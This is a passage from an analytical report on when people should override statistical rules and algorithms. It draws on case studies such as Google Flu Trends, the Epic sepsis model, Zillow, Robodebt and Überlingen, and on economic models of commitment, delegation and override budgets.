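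The engineers updated the model that year, and its later errors look more like the result of a change in the link between searches and illness. In June 2011 Google began suggesting related search terms, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could produce more flu-related searches without any more flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 terms it used. Media panic over flu, the usual explanation at the time, may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13 but can't account for two years of errors in the same direction. The Lucas critique does not apply here, because Google redesigned search for its customers and its business, and nobody was responding to the flu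 estimates.

The comparison with simpler methods is more damaging than the overshoot itself.

| Method | Mean absolute error, 2011–13 |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Forecast from the CDC's own delayed data | 0.311 |
| Both combined, corrected for recent errors | 0.232 |

Doctors would have done better with the CDC's old figures than with the search-based estimates. But adding the search data to those figures cut the remaining error by a quarter, so the searches carried useful information even when the estimates were badly wrong. One week's error also predicted the next week's, so someone checking the estimates against the CDC's reports as they came in could have corrected much of the bias without knowing what had caused it.

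### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary program that reads a patient's electronic record and warns staff of the risk. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on patients from outside its development data. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives their results as a sensitivity of 33 per cent, a positive predictive value of 12 per cent and an AUC of 0.63, all worse than earlier reports had suggested. The first two figures mean that for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model identified 33, missed 67 and gave about 240 false warnings. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

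A different mix of patients could by itself explain some of this. If 70 of every 1,000 patients in a hospital had sepsis, then with the figures above the alarm would catch 23 of them and also go off for about 170 of the other 930. In a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 had sepsis, an alarm with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 7 and give nearly 180 false alarms, so fewer than 4 per cent of its warnings would be right.

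The AUC also varied widely, however, and how common sepsis is does not by itself affect it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. Perhaps sepsis was harder to tell from other illnesses in some hospitals' patients, or some hospitals recorded the same facts differently, which would change the link between the recorded facts and sepsis. Part of the spread may also come from the tests, since researchers can judge every prediction or only the highest one for each patient. The results are good evidence that a hospital can't rely on an accuracy figure from elsewhere, but they don't show which kind of shift occurred.

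Epic has since rebuilt the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That looks like an improvement, though Wong and colleagues had tested the old version on different patients. Accuracy still differed widely between institutions, and most warnings were false. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

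### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell, using an algorithm to help set its offers. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). Zillow gave up the business in November 2021. It wrote off about $304 million because it had bought houses in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth (Zillow Group, 2021). It had bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so the write-down came to about $31,000 for each house bought.

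Barton blamed unpredictable prices, and the market had slowed. In what seems to have been Zillow's main price range, annual growth in the number of houses sold fell from 48 per cent in May 2021 to about 3 per cent, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021). On his account, the relationship between what Zillow knew about a house and its price six months later had changed.

Shareholders who sued Zillow give a different account. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised their allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024) but had not yet ruled on them. The shareholders alleged that Zillow was behind its competitors and launched "Project Ketchup" to buy houses faster. Managers added "overlays" to the algorithm's prices, raising offers by as much as 7 per cent, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. They also alleged that the company cut contractors'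 rates and the amount of work it gave them. Many contractors then turned down its jobs, leaving it with a backlog of unsold houses as the market cooled.

Zillow's sales revenue that quarter averaged about $387,000 a house, and 7 per cent of that is $27,000. So if the allegations are true and the overlays were often near their maximum, they could account for most of the write-down. Managers who changed the algorithm's answers would then be largely responsible for a failure that is usually blamed on the algorithm. They would have been adding a second rule, a general mark-up, rather than overriding the algorithm case by case on private information about particular houses.

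A third possible explanation is that sellers responded to the pricing rule and were more likely to accept offers that were too high. This could cause losses even without a changed market or a mark-up. If an algorithm prices two $300,000 houses at $280,000 and $320,000, its average error is zero. But the first owner is likely to decline and the second to accept, so the company would probably buy only the second house and overpay by $20,000. A company can miss this problem for years if rising prices cover the loss. It is unclear how much Zillow lost this way.

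The results of Opendoor, a rival that stayed in the business, slightly support the market explanation. *One Year Later* (2022) reports that Opendoor wrote off $573 million in the third quarter of 2022, almost as much per house in stock as Zillow had. It also estimates that quitting saved Zillow at least a billion dollars in further losses. But Opendoor could have been making the same mistakes as Zillow, so its losses do not rule out errors by Zillow's algorithm or its managers.

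### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong without any change in conditions because its proxy was bad from the start. People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax records, which showed earnings for longer periods. According to Information Age, the department divided a person's yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported.

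Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and is out of work and on benefits for the other 13, when she correctly reports no income. Her average income is $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme attributes $1,000 to her in every fortnight in which she earned nothing, or $13,000 in all. If the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the averaged figures entitle her to only $100 a fortnight, and she appears to owe 13 × $500 = $6,500. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she was not claiming benefits then, so this does not reduce the debt.

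Averaging works for somebody with a steady wage all year. People often need income support for part of a year because their wage was not steady, so the scheme applied averaging to the people it suited least. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the official inquiry, had warned about this in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought then, "they can't possibly have done that".

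That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023 and found that the scheme's use of income averaging did not produce accurate results. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the commission calls it "unsound" to think that averaging alone could prove a debt. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each.

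An official who had to establish what a person earned in a given fortnight before raising a debt would have noticed the problem with averaging almost at once. The scheme removed that check and left people to dispute debts afterwards. Some did so successfully, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. A successful appeal works like a late override, cancelling one debt but leaving the rule in place. Because the fault lay in the formula, individual exceptions were the wrong remedy, however many were made. The commission, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the system as "extremely rigid" once officials had coded its rules.

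### Petrov and the missile warning

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer that analysed satellite data reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. But radar could detect missiles only minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar sighting can't have been strong evidence when he had to decide. By his own account in Peace Magazine, he decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess and "a funny feeling in my gut".

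The officer's guess that the alarm was false was still a good one. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was one in a million, and the system gave a false alarm one night in a thousand. Even if it never missed a real attack, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. Those numbers are invented, but false alarms did happen often, and a real attack never had. However, an officer who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would also have been right that night, so we can learn little from the real officer's success about how well he, or officers like him, could have recognised a real attack.

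The popular account that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is also exaggerated. The alert had already gone up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more levels would have assessed it. Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, and probably would not have launched anything until warheads exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov deserves credit for overriding the computer's assessment under great stress, but the decision to launch was never his. No official inquiry into that night is public, so much of the story rests on his own recollections.

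### The collision at Überlingen

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, gives a thorough account of the mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing cargo plane were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Both carried TCAS, an automated system of last resort that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

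| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

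The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued. In the BFU's reconstruction of the last minute, one person in the Tupolev's cockpit points out that "it says 'climb'", and another says of the controller, "He is guiding us down." The copilot questioned the descent twice, but nobody pursued the question. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The altitudes suggest that either the controller or TCAS could have kept the aircraft apart, so long as both crews followed the same one. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when it reached the crossing point. If the Boeing's crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, as the controller expected, they would have passed about 1,100 feet above it. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The Tupolev's crew could see the order to climb but not the matching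 order for the Boeing to descend, and BFU found that they had failed to allow for that second order.

The wording of the crew's operations manual also supported their decision, because it put air traffic control first in avoiding collisions. BFU judged the international regulations on TCAS to be incomplete and partly contradictory. But the controller the crew relied on had much less information than they supposed. He was covering two workstations by himself while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning, and he did not know it. His telephone lines were also down, so a colleague in Karlsruhe who saw the danger two minutes before the collision could not reach him.

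The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This removes nearly all of the crew's discretion but keeps an exception for something like a broken-leg case. Limiting discretion makes sense when a rule coordinates two parties, because an override in one cockpit makes obedience in the other dangerous. Petrov's case was different because nobody's safety depended on his agreeing with the computer.

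### From single cases to rates

Each of these cases shows that a certain kind of failure can happen, and often how. A single case is enough to refute a sweeping claim, such as that a model built from 50 million search terms must be safe, or that a human instruction is always better than an automated one in an emergency. But the cases are nearly useless for estimating how often such failures happen, because journalists and inquiries tend to investigate decisions that ended in harm. They rarely report on a sepsis model that works well in a new hospital, or a crew that ignores a TCAS order and lands safely.

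Suppose that at each of two airlines, pilots override automated warnings 1,000 times. The pilots are right 900 times at the first airline and 100 times at the second, and each airline has one crash. The two accident reports could be identical, although the first airline might have good reason to let its pilots keep using their judgement and the second to forbid it. To distinguish the two airlines, investigators would have to count the uneventful overrides as well as the crashes, and the times pilots obeyed a warning that was wrong.

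## Arguments for keeping to a rule and for allowing exceptions

Few organisations have such counts when they introduce a rule, so they usually rely on more general arguments to decide how much discretion to allow. One argument for allowing little is that following the rule leads to better decisions than relying on people's judgment. Other arguments hold even if the people in charge judge every case well.

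### Accuracy

In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl accepted that broken-leg cases exist and that nobody could write them all into a formula, but objected that people think they see far more of them than there are. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, build on this objection to argue generally against "selective defection", which means following a rule except when one thinks it is wrong.

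They start from the premise that a well-tested rule is more accurate than the expert, so when the two disagree, the rule is more often right. They add that experts who are allowed to override a rule do so much too often, and cite work from 1966 to 1984 in which people who saw a rule's predictions and could depart from them did worse than the rule alone.

The point about disagreements is true but weaker than it seems. Suppose a rule is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an expert in 70, and they disagree in 30. The rule is then right in 20 of those 30 and the expert in 10. If she overrides the rule every time they disagree, the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 70. But if she overrides it in only eight of those cases and is right in six, the number rises to 84. So the argument also depends on the claim that people can't tell which of their disagreements to act on.

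Bishop and Trout have some good evidence for that claim. In the 1960s many clinicians diagnosed patients from their drawings of people, believing, for instance, that paranoid patients drew large eyes. Loren and Jean Chapman paired 45 patients' drawings with six diagnoses at random and showed the pairs to psychology students. The students reported nearly the same links that clinicians claimed to see in practice, although the pairs contained no such links. A board member who thinks he has noticed that evasive men reoffend may also be seeing a link that doesn't exist.

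People are often wrong even when they feel certain. When people in another experiment put the odds that their answer was correct at 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time. However, overconfidence disappears or even reverses on very easy questions, and whether a man with a broken leg will go to the cinema is a very easy question. This fits Meehl's 1957 advice to depart from a well-tested rule when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom".

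In 1986 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn summed up the case for keeping to a rule as accepting error to make less error. A statistical rule will get some cases wrong, but someone who tries to get every case right may make more mistakes. Dawes described an experiment, in a passage quoted on the website Read the Sequences, in which people earned a nickel for each correct prediction of a random sequence. Over 1,000 trials they predicted the more common event 76 per cent of the time. If that event came up 70 per cent of the time, predicting it on every trial would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Mixing predictions as they did, with no way of knowing when to switch, would have been right only about 60 per cent of the time. Einhorn regarded both accepting error and trying to eliminate it as gambles, though, because someone who attributes every miss to chance will overlook real patterns.

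Some clinicians denied that averages apply to single cases. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, argued in 1942 that even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he either will or won't, for causes particular to him. Bradford Hill, an early advocate of randomised trials in medicine, answered such arguments by saying that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no guide to treatment either. Hill seems right, but a doctor may still know something that puts the patient in a smaller and more relevant group than the one the average came from.

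The better reply to the accuracy argument is that it concerns people's average skill under stable conditions. A particular group of judges or managers may be better than average at choosing exceptions, and researchers can measure whether it is. *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (Bishop and Trout, 2002) accepts that experts may improve on a rule when they have evidence that the rule leaves out and that researchers have found to matter. A later chapter by Bishop and Trout adds that this works best where a well-supported theory explains the rule's success. One example is a four-item score for the extent of prostate cancer, since doctors understand why three of the items are informative. Bishop and Trout expect the expert's advantage to be temporary, because someone can build the extra knowledge into a new rule. That is plausible for a new blood test, but not for "broken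 leg" cases, which are too rare and too varied to build into a rule.

Recht points out that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years as conditions change. Bishop and Trout agree that keeping a rule current is often more important than working out when to override it, but they deny that an unfamiliar setting is by itself a reason to prefer judgement. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a score for predicting violent reoffending, came mainly from research on Canadian psychiatric patients. Officials in India deciding whether to use it without a local test should ask whether it would predict better than their own unaided judgement, not whether it would work as well as in Canada. Bishop and Trout would favour the score. This is reasonable if nobody knows anything specific about the new setting, but much less so if, say, the officials know that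 their police record offences differently from Canadian police.

Changing conditions may also call for a simpler rule rather than a human decision. In *On ignoring scientific evidence*, Hogarth (2006) describes how Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested 22 forecasting methods on 111 business and economic series in 1979. A very simple method that relied mostly on the last few observations beat many complicated ones that had fitted the past more closely. The series did not necessarily keep to their old patterns, so fitting the past closely helped little. Later competitions, one of them with 3,003 series, also found that complicated methods did not necessarily forecast better. Hogarth accepts, however, that nobody can build an adequate model for some problems, and that clinical judgement does better than a formula in those cases.

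### Commitment

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued for rules even when the policymaker is well informed, wants what the public wants, and always chooses the best available action. The problem is that people make their own decisions before the policymaker acts, and can predict what the policymaker will do.

One of their examples is a flood plain, where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses exist, however, it is best to protect them with dams. People foresee this, so they build there. If the government could bind itself never to build the dams, people would not build the houses.

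Their best-known example is inflation. Take the earlier equation for unemployment, u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. Suppose the government would like unemployment of 3 per cent and no inflation, and tries to minimise the loss

L = (u − 3)² + 0.25π².

1. The government promises zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps the promise, unemployment is 5 per cent and the loss is 4.
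2. With expectations at zero, though, it can do better. Inflation of 2 per cent would bring unemployment down to 4 and the loss down to 2, so it breaks the promise.
3. People work this out and expect 2 per cent. The government's best choice is then 3 per cent. For any expected rate, its best choice is 2 + πᵉ/2.
4. What people expect and what the government chooses agree only at 4 per cent. Nobody is surprised any more, so unemployment is back at 5, and the loss is 8.

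If the government now chose zero inflation while people still expected 4 per cent, unemployment would rise to 7 per cent and the loss to 16. Although each of its choices was the best one at the time, its loss is twice that of a government that could not choose.

This argument only works if people act on their expectations beforehand and the decider is then tempted to go against those expectations. It applies to deadlines for student essays. Once an essay is late, refusing it may do nobody any good, but students who expect leniency will start later. The argument doesn't apply to releasing a prisoner who has had a stroke, because the prospect of parole doesn't make prisoners more likely to have strokes.

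### An exit that costs something

Keeping a binding promise is harmful when something goes badly wrong. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann studied a compromise in which the government can break its commitment but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the inflation example, suppose that one year in 20, a crisis adds eight points to unemployment after people have formed their expectations, and that leaving the zero-inflation rule carries a penalty of 10, measured on the same scale as the loss.

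| Arrangement | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a crisis | Average loss, with any exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation, no exceptions | 0% | 0% | 8.8 |
| Zero inflation, exit at a cost of 10 | 0% | 10.3% | 8.0 |
| Free choice every year | 4.4% | 12.4% | 13.0 |

In an ordinary year, leaving the rule would save the government about 2.5, which is less than the exit cost of 10. In a crisis, leaving saves about 53. The government therefore has reason to leave only when a shock is large, and no one has to define a crisis in advance. If people could agree on a definition beforehand, they could write the right response into the rule and avoid the exit cost as well.

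Allowing exceptions can fail if the penalty for leaving the rule is too small. With a penalty of only 3, the government would still keep to zero in ordinary years as long as people expected it to. But if people came to expect it to choose freely, leaving the rule would reduce its losses by 9.7 even in an ordinary year, so it would leave, as they expected.

In Lohmann's model, the government delegates monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. After a large shock, the banker moves policy toward what the government wants, just far enough that overruling isn't worth the penalty. The government never has to use its power to overrule, but that power still affects policy, so a record with no overrides does not prove that the power is useless.

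### Rules and standards in law

In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 50. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, they leave much of that decision to a court afterwards. Kaplow compared the costs of drafting, applying and obeying each.

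Suppose it costs $100,000 to study a chemical and draft a detailed rule for disposing of it, and $10,000 to draft a standard that requires "safe disposal". For each disposal, finding out what the law requires and checking that the firm complied costs $50 under the rule. It costs $950 under the standard, because the firm needs advice and an inspector has to judge each case individually. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 100 disposals. It may also lead to better behaviour, since firms that can't afford advice have to guess what a standard means, and some will be careless while others take pointless precautions.

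Kaplow argued, against the common view, that rules need not fit individual cases worse than standards do. A rule can have 50 exceptions, and a court can apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts. People who complain that rules are crude are often comparing a simple rule with a standard applied by an ideal judge.

The same arithmetic also supports leaving some questions open. A parole board might see one paralysed burglar in ten years, and it would be wasteful to draft a provision for him and for every other rare misfortune. The calculation also has to include the money and effort required of everyone involved. Robodebt was cheap for the department to apply partly because people who received false debt notices had to disprove them.

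Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law, defended rules that everyone admits are sometimes wrong, most fully in his book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Suppose a restaurant bans dogs so that they don't annoy the customers. The ban also keeps out dogs that would lie quietly under the table. If the waiter may admit any dog that he thinks will behave, the restaurant hardly has a rule, because he is judging which dogs are annoying. On Schauer's account, a rule makes a difference only if people sometimes follow it when they think the result is worse. Following the ban even then can be worthwhile, because the waiter will misjudge some dogs, and his mistakes may do more harm than the ban's. A rule also settles who has the authority to decide, in this case the owner.

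It still seems perverse to follow a rule when it clearly defeats its own purpose. Schauer allows for exceptions by treating rules as strong presumptions. The waiter may depart from the ban if the reasons for doing so are exceptionally strong, but not if they seem only slightly better than the reasons against. This is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs and has a similar weakness. The waiter has to look at the reasons to find out how strong they are, and once he has, an ordinary reason may seem exceptional to him.

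### Equal treatment

If one member of a parole board releases 70 per cent of applicants and another releases 40 per cent, and the clerk hands out files at random, the result for at least 30 applicants in every 100 depends on which member gets the file. This is unfair even if neither member is prejudiced and both are equally accurate. A points score with a cut-off gives the same answer whoever adds it up. According to Recht, Burgess thought his score could make parole in Illinois fairer and less political.

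But consistency is worth less when the record leaves out something important, because a score treats people alike only on the facts recorded. Two burglars with seven points each get the same answer even if one is paralysed. Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, and it was still unfair to people with irregular wages.

I would be wrong to conclude from this that any exception is as fair as the rule.

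An exception is compatible with equal treatment only if the board would make it for anyone else in the same position. An exception for someone who has had a stroke easily passes this test, but one based on a member's impression that a man is sincere does not, because the next member to meet him might not share that impression.

### Lobbying and gaming

Discretion also gives people a reason to lobby for exceptions. Suppose 100 applicants each value an exception at $1,000, and each believes that a good lawyer would raise their chance of getting one by ten percentage points. Each would pay a lawyer up to $100, for a total of up to $10,000. If they all hire lawyers, their efforts may cancel out, and if only some can afford to, the others are worse off than before. Officials who cannot make exceptions can turn everyone down without giving offence, and applicants have no reason to bribe them for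 one.

People can instead game a rule they know, like the prisoners who take a job for a week to earn a point. An official with discretion could see how short the job was and ignore it. The board could also keep the score secret, but then honest applicants would not know what to work towards, and nobody outside the board could check that it treated them equally.

Whether gaming the score or lobbying officials is the worse problem depends on how easily people can change what the score measures. A score based on fixed facts is hard to game, whereas a sympathetic official may be easy to influence. If most of the points come from short courses and brief jobs, which people can take just to raise their score, lobbying may be the smaller danger.

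### How much discretion, and in what form

The accuracy argument supports allowing exceptions only for facts that are decisive and easy to verify. Bishop and Trout add that someone who has made an exception should go back to the rule for the next case. People whose exceptions usually turn out well, by the kind of count Meehl wanted, could have more freedom to make them.

Kydland and Prescott's argument bears on how much discretion to allow only where people act in anticipation of that discretion. In those cases, Lohmann's model suggests a penalty for departing from the rule, large enough that the decider will accept it only when a great deal is at stake. Kaplow's comparison supports detailed rules for common situations and open standards for rare ones. Under Schauer's presumption, officials may depart from a rule only for unusually strong reasons. Equal treatment requires written reasons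 that later applicants can rely on. The danger of lobbying is a reason to give the decision to someone applicants cannot easily approach.

These recommendations can conflict. Publishing the reasons for an exception helps the next applicant with the same problem, but it also lets everyone else learn what to claim. A penalty for making exceptions that a government would readily accept in an economic crisis might stop a board member from releasing the paralysed burglar, since his release matters a great deal to him and perhaps very little to her. For single cases like his, it would make more sense to require proof, such as a report from an independent doctor.

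Another possibility is to limit discretion by score. Hogarth describes a large academic programme whose director of admissions spent an enormous amount of time each year reading applications. A faculty committee proposed letting a statistical model admit the top 10 per cent and reject the bottom 10 per cent, leaving him to judge the rest as before. He did not welcome the idea, partly because he could no longer have claimed to read every file. His reaction may have been mostly pride, but under the proposal an applicant who reached the top tenth with a forged exam result would have got in without the director seeing the file.

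## Models of when an override pays and how many to allow

Whether the admissions director should see such a file depends on how common forged results are, how many of them he would catch, and how many honest applicants he would turn away by mistake. A single inequality connects these quantities. It was derived for this report, not taken from the literature, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

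### When an override pays

Suppose the rule is wrong in a share q of cases. A person with discretion overrides it with probability h when it is wrong and with probability f when it is right. A correct override gains b, and a false exception costs c. On average, discretion then adds

q·h·b − (1 − q)·f·c

per case, which is positive when

h/f > ((1 − q)/q) × (c/b).

The left side measures how well the person tells the rule's errors from its successes. The right side rises as the rule's errors become rarer and as false exceptions do more harm. If a director overrides 60 per cent of the rule's errors and 5 per cent of its correct decisions, h/f is 12.

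| Setting | h/f needed | Net result per case |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.02, b = c = 1 | 49 | −0.037 |
| q = 0.2, b = c = 1 | 4 | +0.080 |
| q = 0.02, b = 10, c = 1 | 4.9 | +0.071 |

In 1,000 files, when the rule is wrong in 2% of cases (q = 0.02), he makes 12 correct overrides and 49 false exceptions. If conditions change and the rule is wrong in 20% of cases, he makes 120 correct overrides and 40 false exceptions with the same skill. If the benefit of a correct override equals the harm of a false exception (b = c), his overrides do net harm in the first setting and net good in the second, and he breaks even when the rule is wrong in one case in 13. He also does net good at the lower error rate if the benefit of catching a forgery is ten times the harm of a false exception.

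The share of his overrides that are correct rises from 20 to 75 per cent, so anyone who judged him by that figure alone would think he had improved. The figure is still useful for deciding whether to let him continue. Overrides do more good than harm on average when the share of correct ones exceeds c/(b + c), which is a half when b = c and one in 11 when b is ten times c. The university can apply this test without knowing q, h or f, but it needs to know which overrides were correct. Selective labels often prevent that, since nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have done.

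The example also assumes that h and f stay fixed when conditions change. They may change too, because a director learns what looks suspicious from the files he has read.

He can also change how readily he overrides. Suppose the strength of his suspicion that the rule is wrong varies from file to file, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 when the rule is right and 1.9 when it is wrong. If he overrides whenever his suspicion exceeds 1.64, he gets the h and f of the example, and this cut-off is nearly the best one at q = 0.2. At q = 0.02 the best cut-off is 3.0, and he would override only about four files in 1,000. In 10,000 files he would make about 27 correct overrides and 13 false exceptions, a net gain of about 14 instead of a net loss of 370. This supports Meehl's advice to depart from a good rule very seldom, although at this cut-off the director would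 miss 86 per cent of the rule's errors.

### How far a biased expert may go

So far the director and the university have had the same aims. Economists who study delegation assume instead that the person with private information (the agent) has somewhat different aims from the person with authority (the principal), and that the principal cannot pay the agent to choose differently. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis. The agent needs freedom to use what he knows, but he can also use that freedom to pursue his own aims.

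Suppose a welfare agency lets a caseworker decide the size of an emergency grant. Families' needs are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. Only the caseworker can see what a family needs, but she always wants to pay $200 more. If the agency caps grants at $800, she overpays families who need less than $600 by $200 and gives everyone else $800. If losses grow as the square of the error, $800 is the best cap.

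| Arrangement | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Fixed grant of $500 | $289 |
| Caseworker decides freely | $200 |
| Caseworker decides, up to $800 | $171 |

The cap reduces overpayment to families who need between $600 and $800, but underpays those who need more. These effects balance when the cap equals the average need of the families it affects. Here, those needs range from $600 to $1,000 and average $800. The best cap in this example is $1,000 minus the caseworker's bias. If her bias is $500, the best cap is also $500, and she would pay every family exactly that amount, so the agency could just as well set a fixed grant itself.

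Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave general conditions under which a single permitted range is best, and showed that they hold when the principal's and agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned. According to *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), economists have used this result to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings and maximum tariffs in trade agreements. The related "Ally Principle" is that an agent whose aims are closer to the principal's should have more discretion. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) credits Holmström with proving this under fairly general conditions when the permitted choices form a range, but notes that it can fail when they do not.

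Giving an agent a range to choose from is useless if the agent wants the same thing whatever the facts. A loan officer on commission who always prefers a bigger loan will choose the top of any range, and the bank will learn nothing from his choice. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) finds that it can work better to have such an agent propose an option, which the principal either accepts or vetoes in favor of a default. Managers who approve or reject proposed overrides use a similar arrangement.

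The agency can sometimes do better by limiting several decisions together. Suppose the caseworker's bias is $500 and she has two families to help. If the agency fixes the total at $1,000 and lets her divide it, her bias cancels out because she wants to overpay both families equally. She therefore divides the money according to the difference in their needs, and the typical error falls from $289 to $204 per grant. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds in a similar example that linking two decisions remains worthwhile no matter how large the bias is.

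Frankel's *Selecting Applicants* (2021) applies a limit of this kind to hiring. The firm sees applicants' test results, and the manager also interviews them but may be biased. Under some conditions, the best contract lets him hire any group whose average test score is high enough. If he must hire ten people with an average of at least 75, he can take someone who scored 57 but interviewed brilliantly, if the other nine average at least 77. Because each low-scoring hire means he needs higher scores from the others, he has a reason to save exceptions for the applicants he believes in most, and the firm does not have to judge the interviews itself.

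All these limits depend on knowing roughly how often each situation arises. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked what a principal should do without that knowledge if she wants to keep her worst expected loss as small as possible. Without randomisation, she does best with one of two extremes. In the grant example, these are complete freedom for any bias up to $500 and a fixed grant for any larger bias. She can do better by drawing some of the limits at random. With a bias of $500, the agency always lets the caseworker pay a default of about $408 but never an amount between $408 and $592. It may also allow a range above $592, with a randomly drawn floor and ceiling. For a family with no need, the caseworker would like to pay $500, which is as far from $592 as from $408, so she has no reason to leave the default until the need is large enough. This rule reduces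 the typical error in the worst case from $500 to about $408.

The gap prevents small departures, much as an escape clause with a penalty discourages them. The lottery is harder to defend in a public office because two families with identical needs could get different grants depending on the draw.

The principal may also want to keep some discretion for herself. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) models a principal who relies on an agent's reports and fears that he will use them against her. If she commits fully to a rule, he can choose his reports to game it. Her best protection against the worst case is to commit extensively but not fully, and to ask him only for a yes or a no, however much he knows. On this account, comparing the accuracy of people and algorithms separately overlooks how a person's discretion affects the information both receive.

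### A limited number of overrides

An organisation can also limit how many overrides a person makes. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who may make K overrides over T periods. In each period, two households compete for one place. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off, and an override gives it to the other. The gain from overriding is how much more the other household would benefit from the place, or zero if it would benefit less. If both households' benefits are drawn from the same distribution, the gain is positive half the time.

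Calling this a gain assumes that total benefit is what matters. Someone who thinks the worst-off household has the stronger claim would say the rule was right and the caseworker replaced its aim with a different one.

Let V(τ, k) be the best expected total with τ periods and k overrides left. The caseworker should override if the gain is at least

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is what the override would be worth if she saved it. This threshold falls as time runs out, because there are fewer chances left to use the override, and it also falls if she has more overrides in hand.

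With two periods and one override, the calculation is short. Suppose gains follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 when they exist. In the second period she should use the override on any gain, so an override saved until then is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the first period she should therefore override only for a gain of at least 0.5, and the chance of that is 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or about 30 per cent. Her expected gain is

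0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.80.

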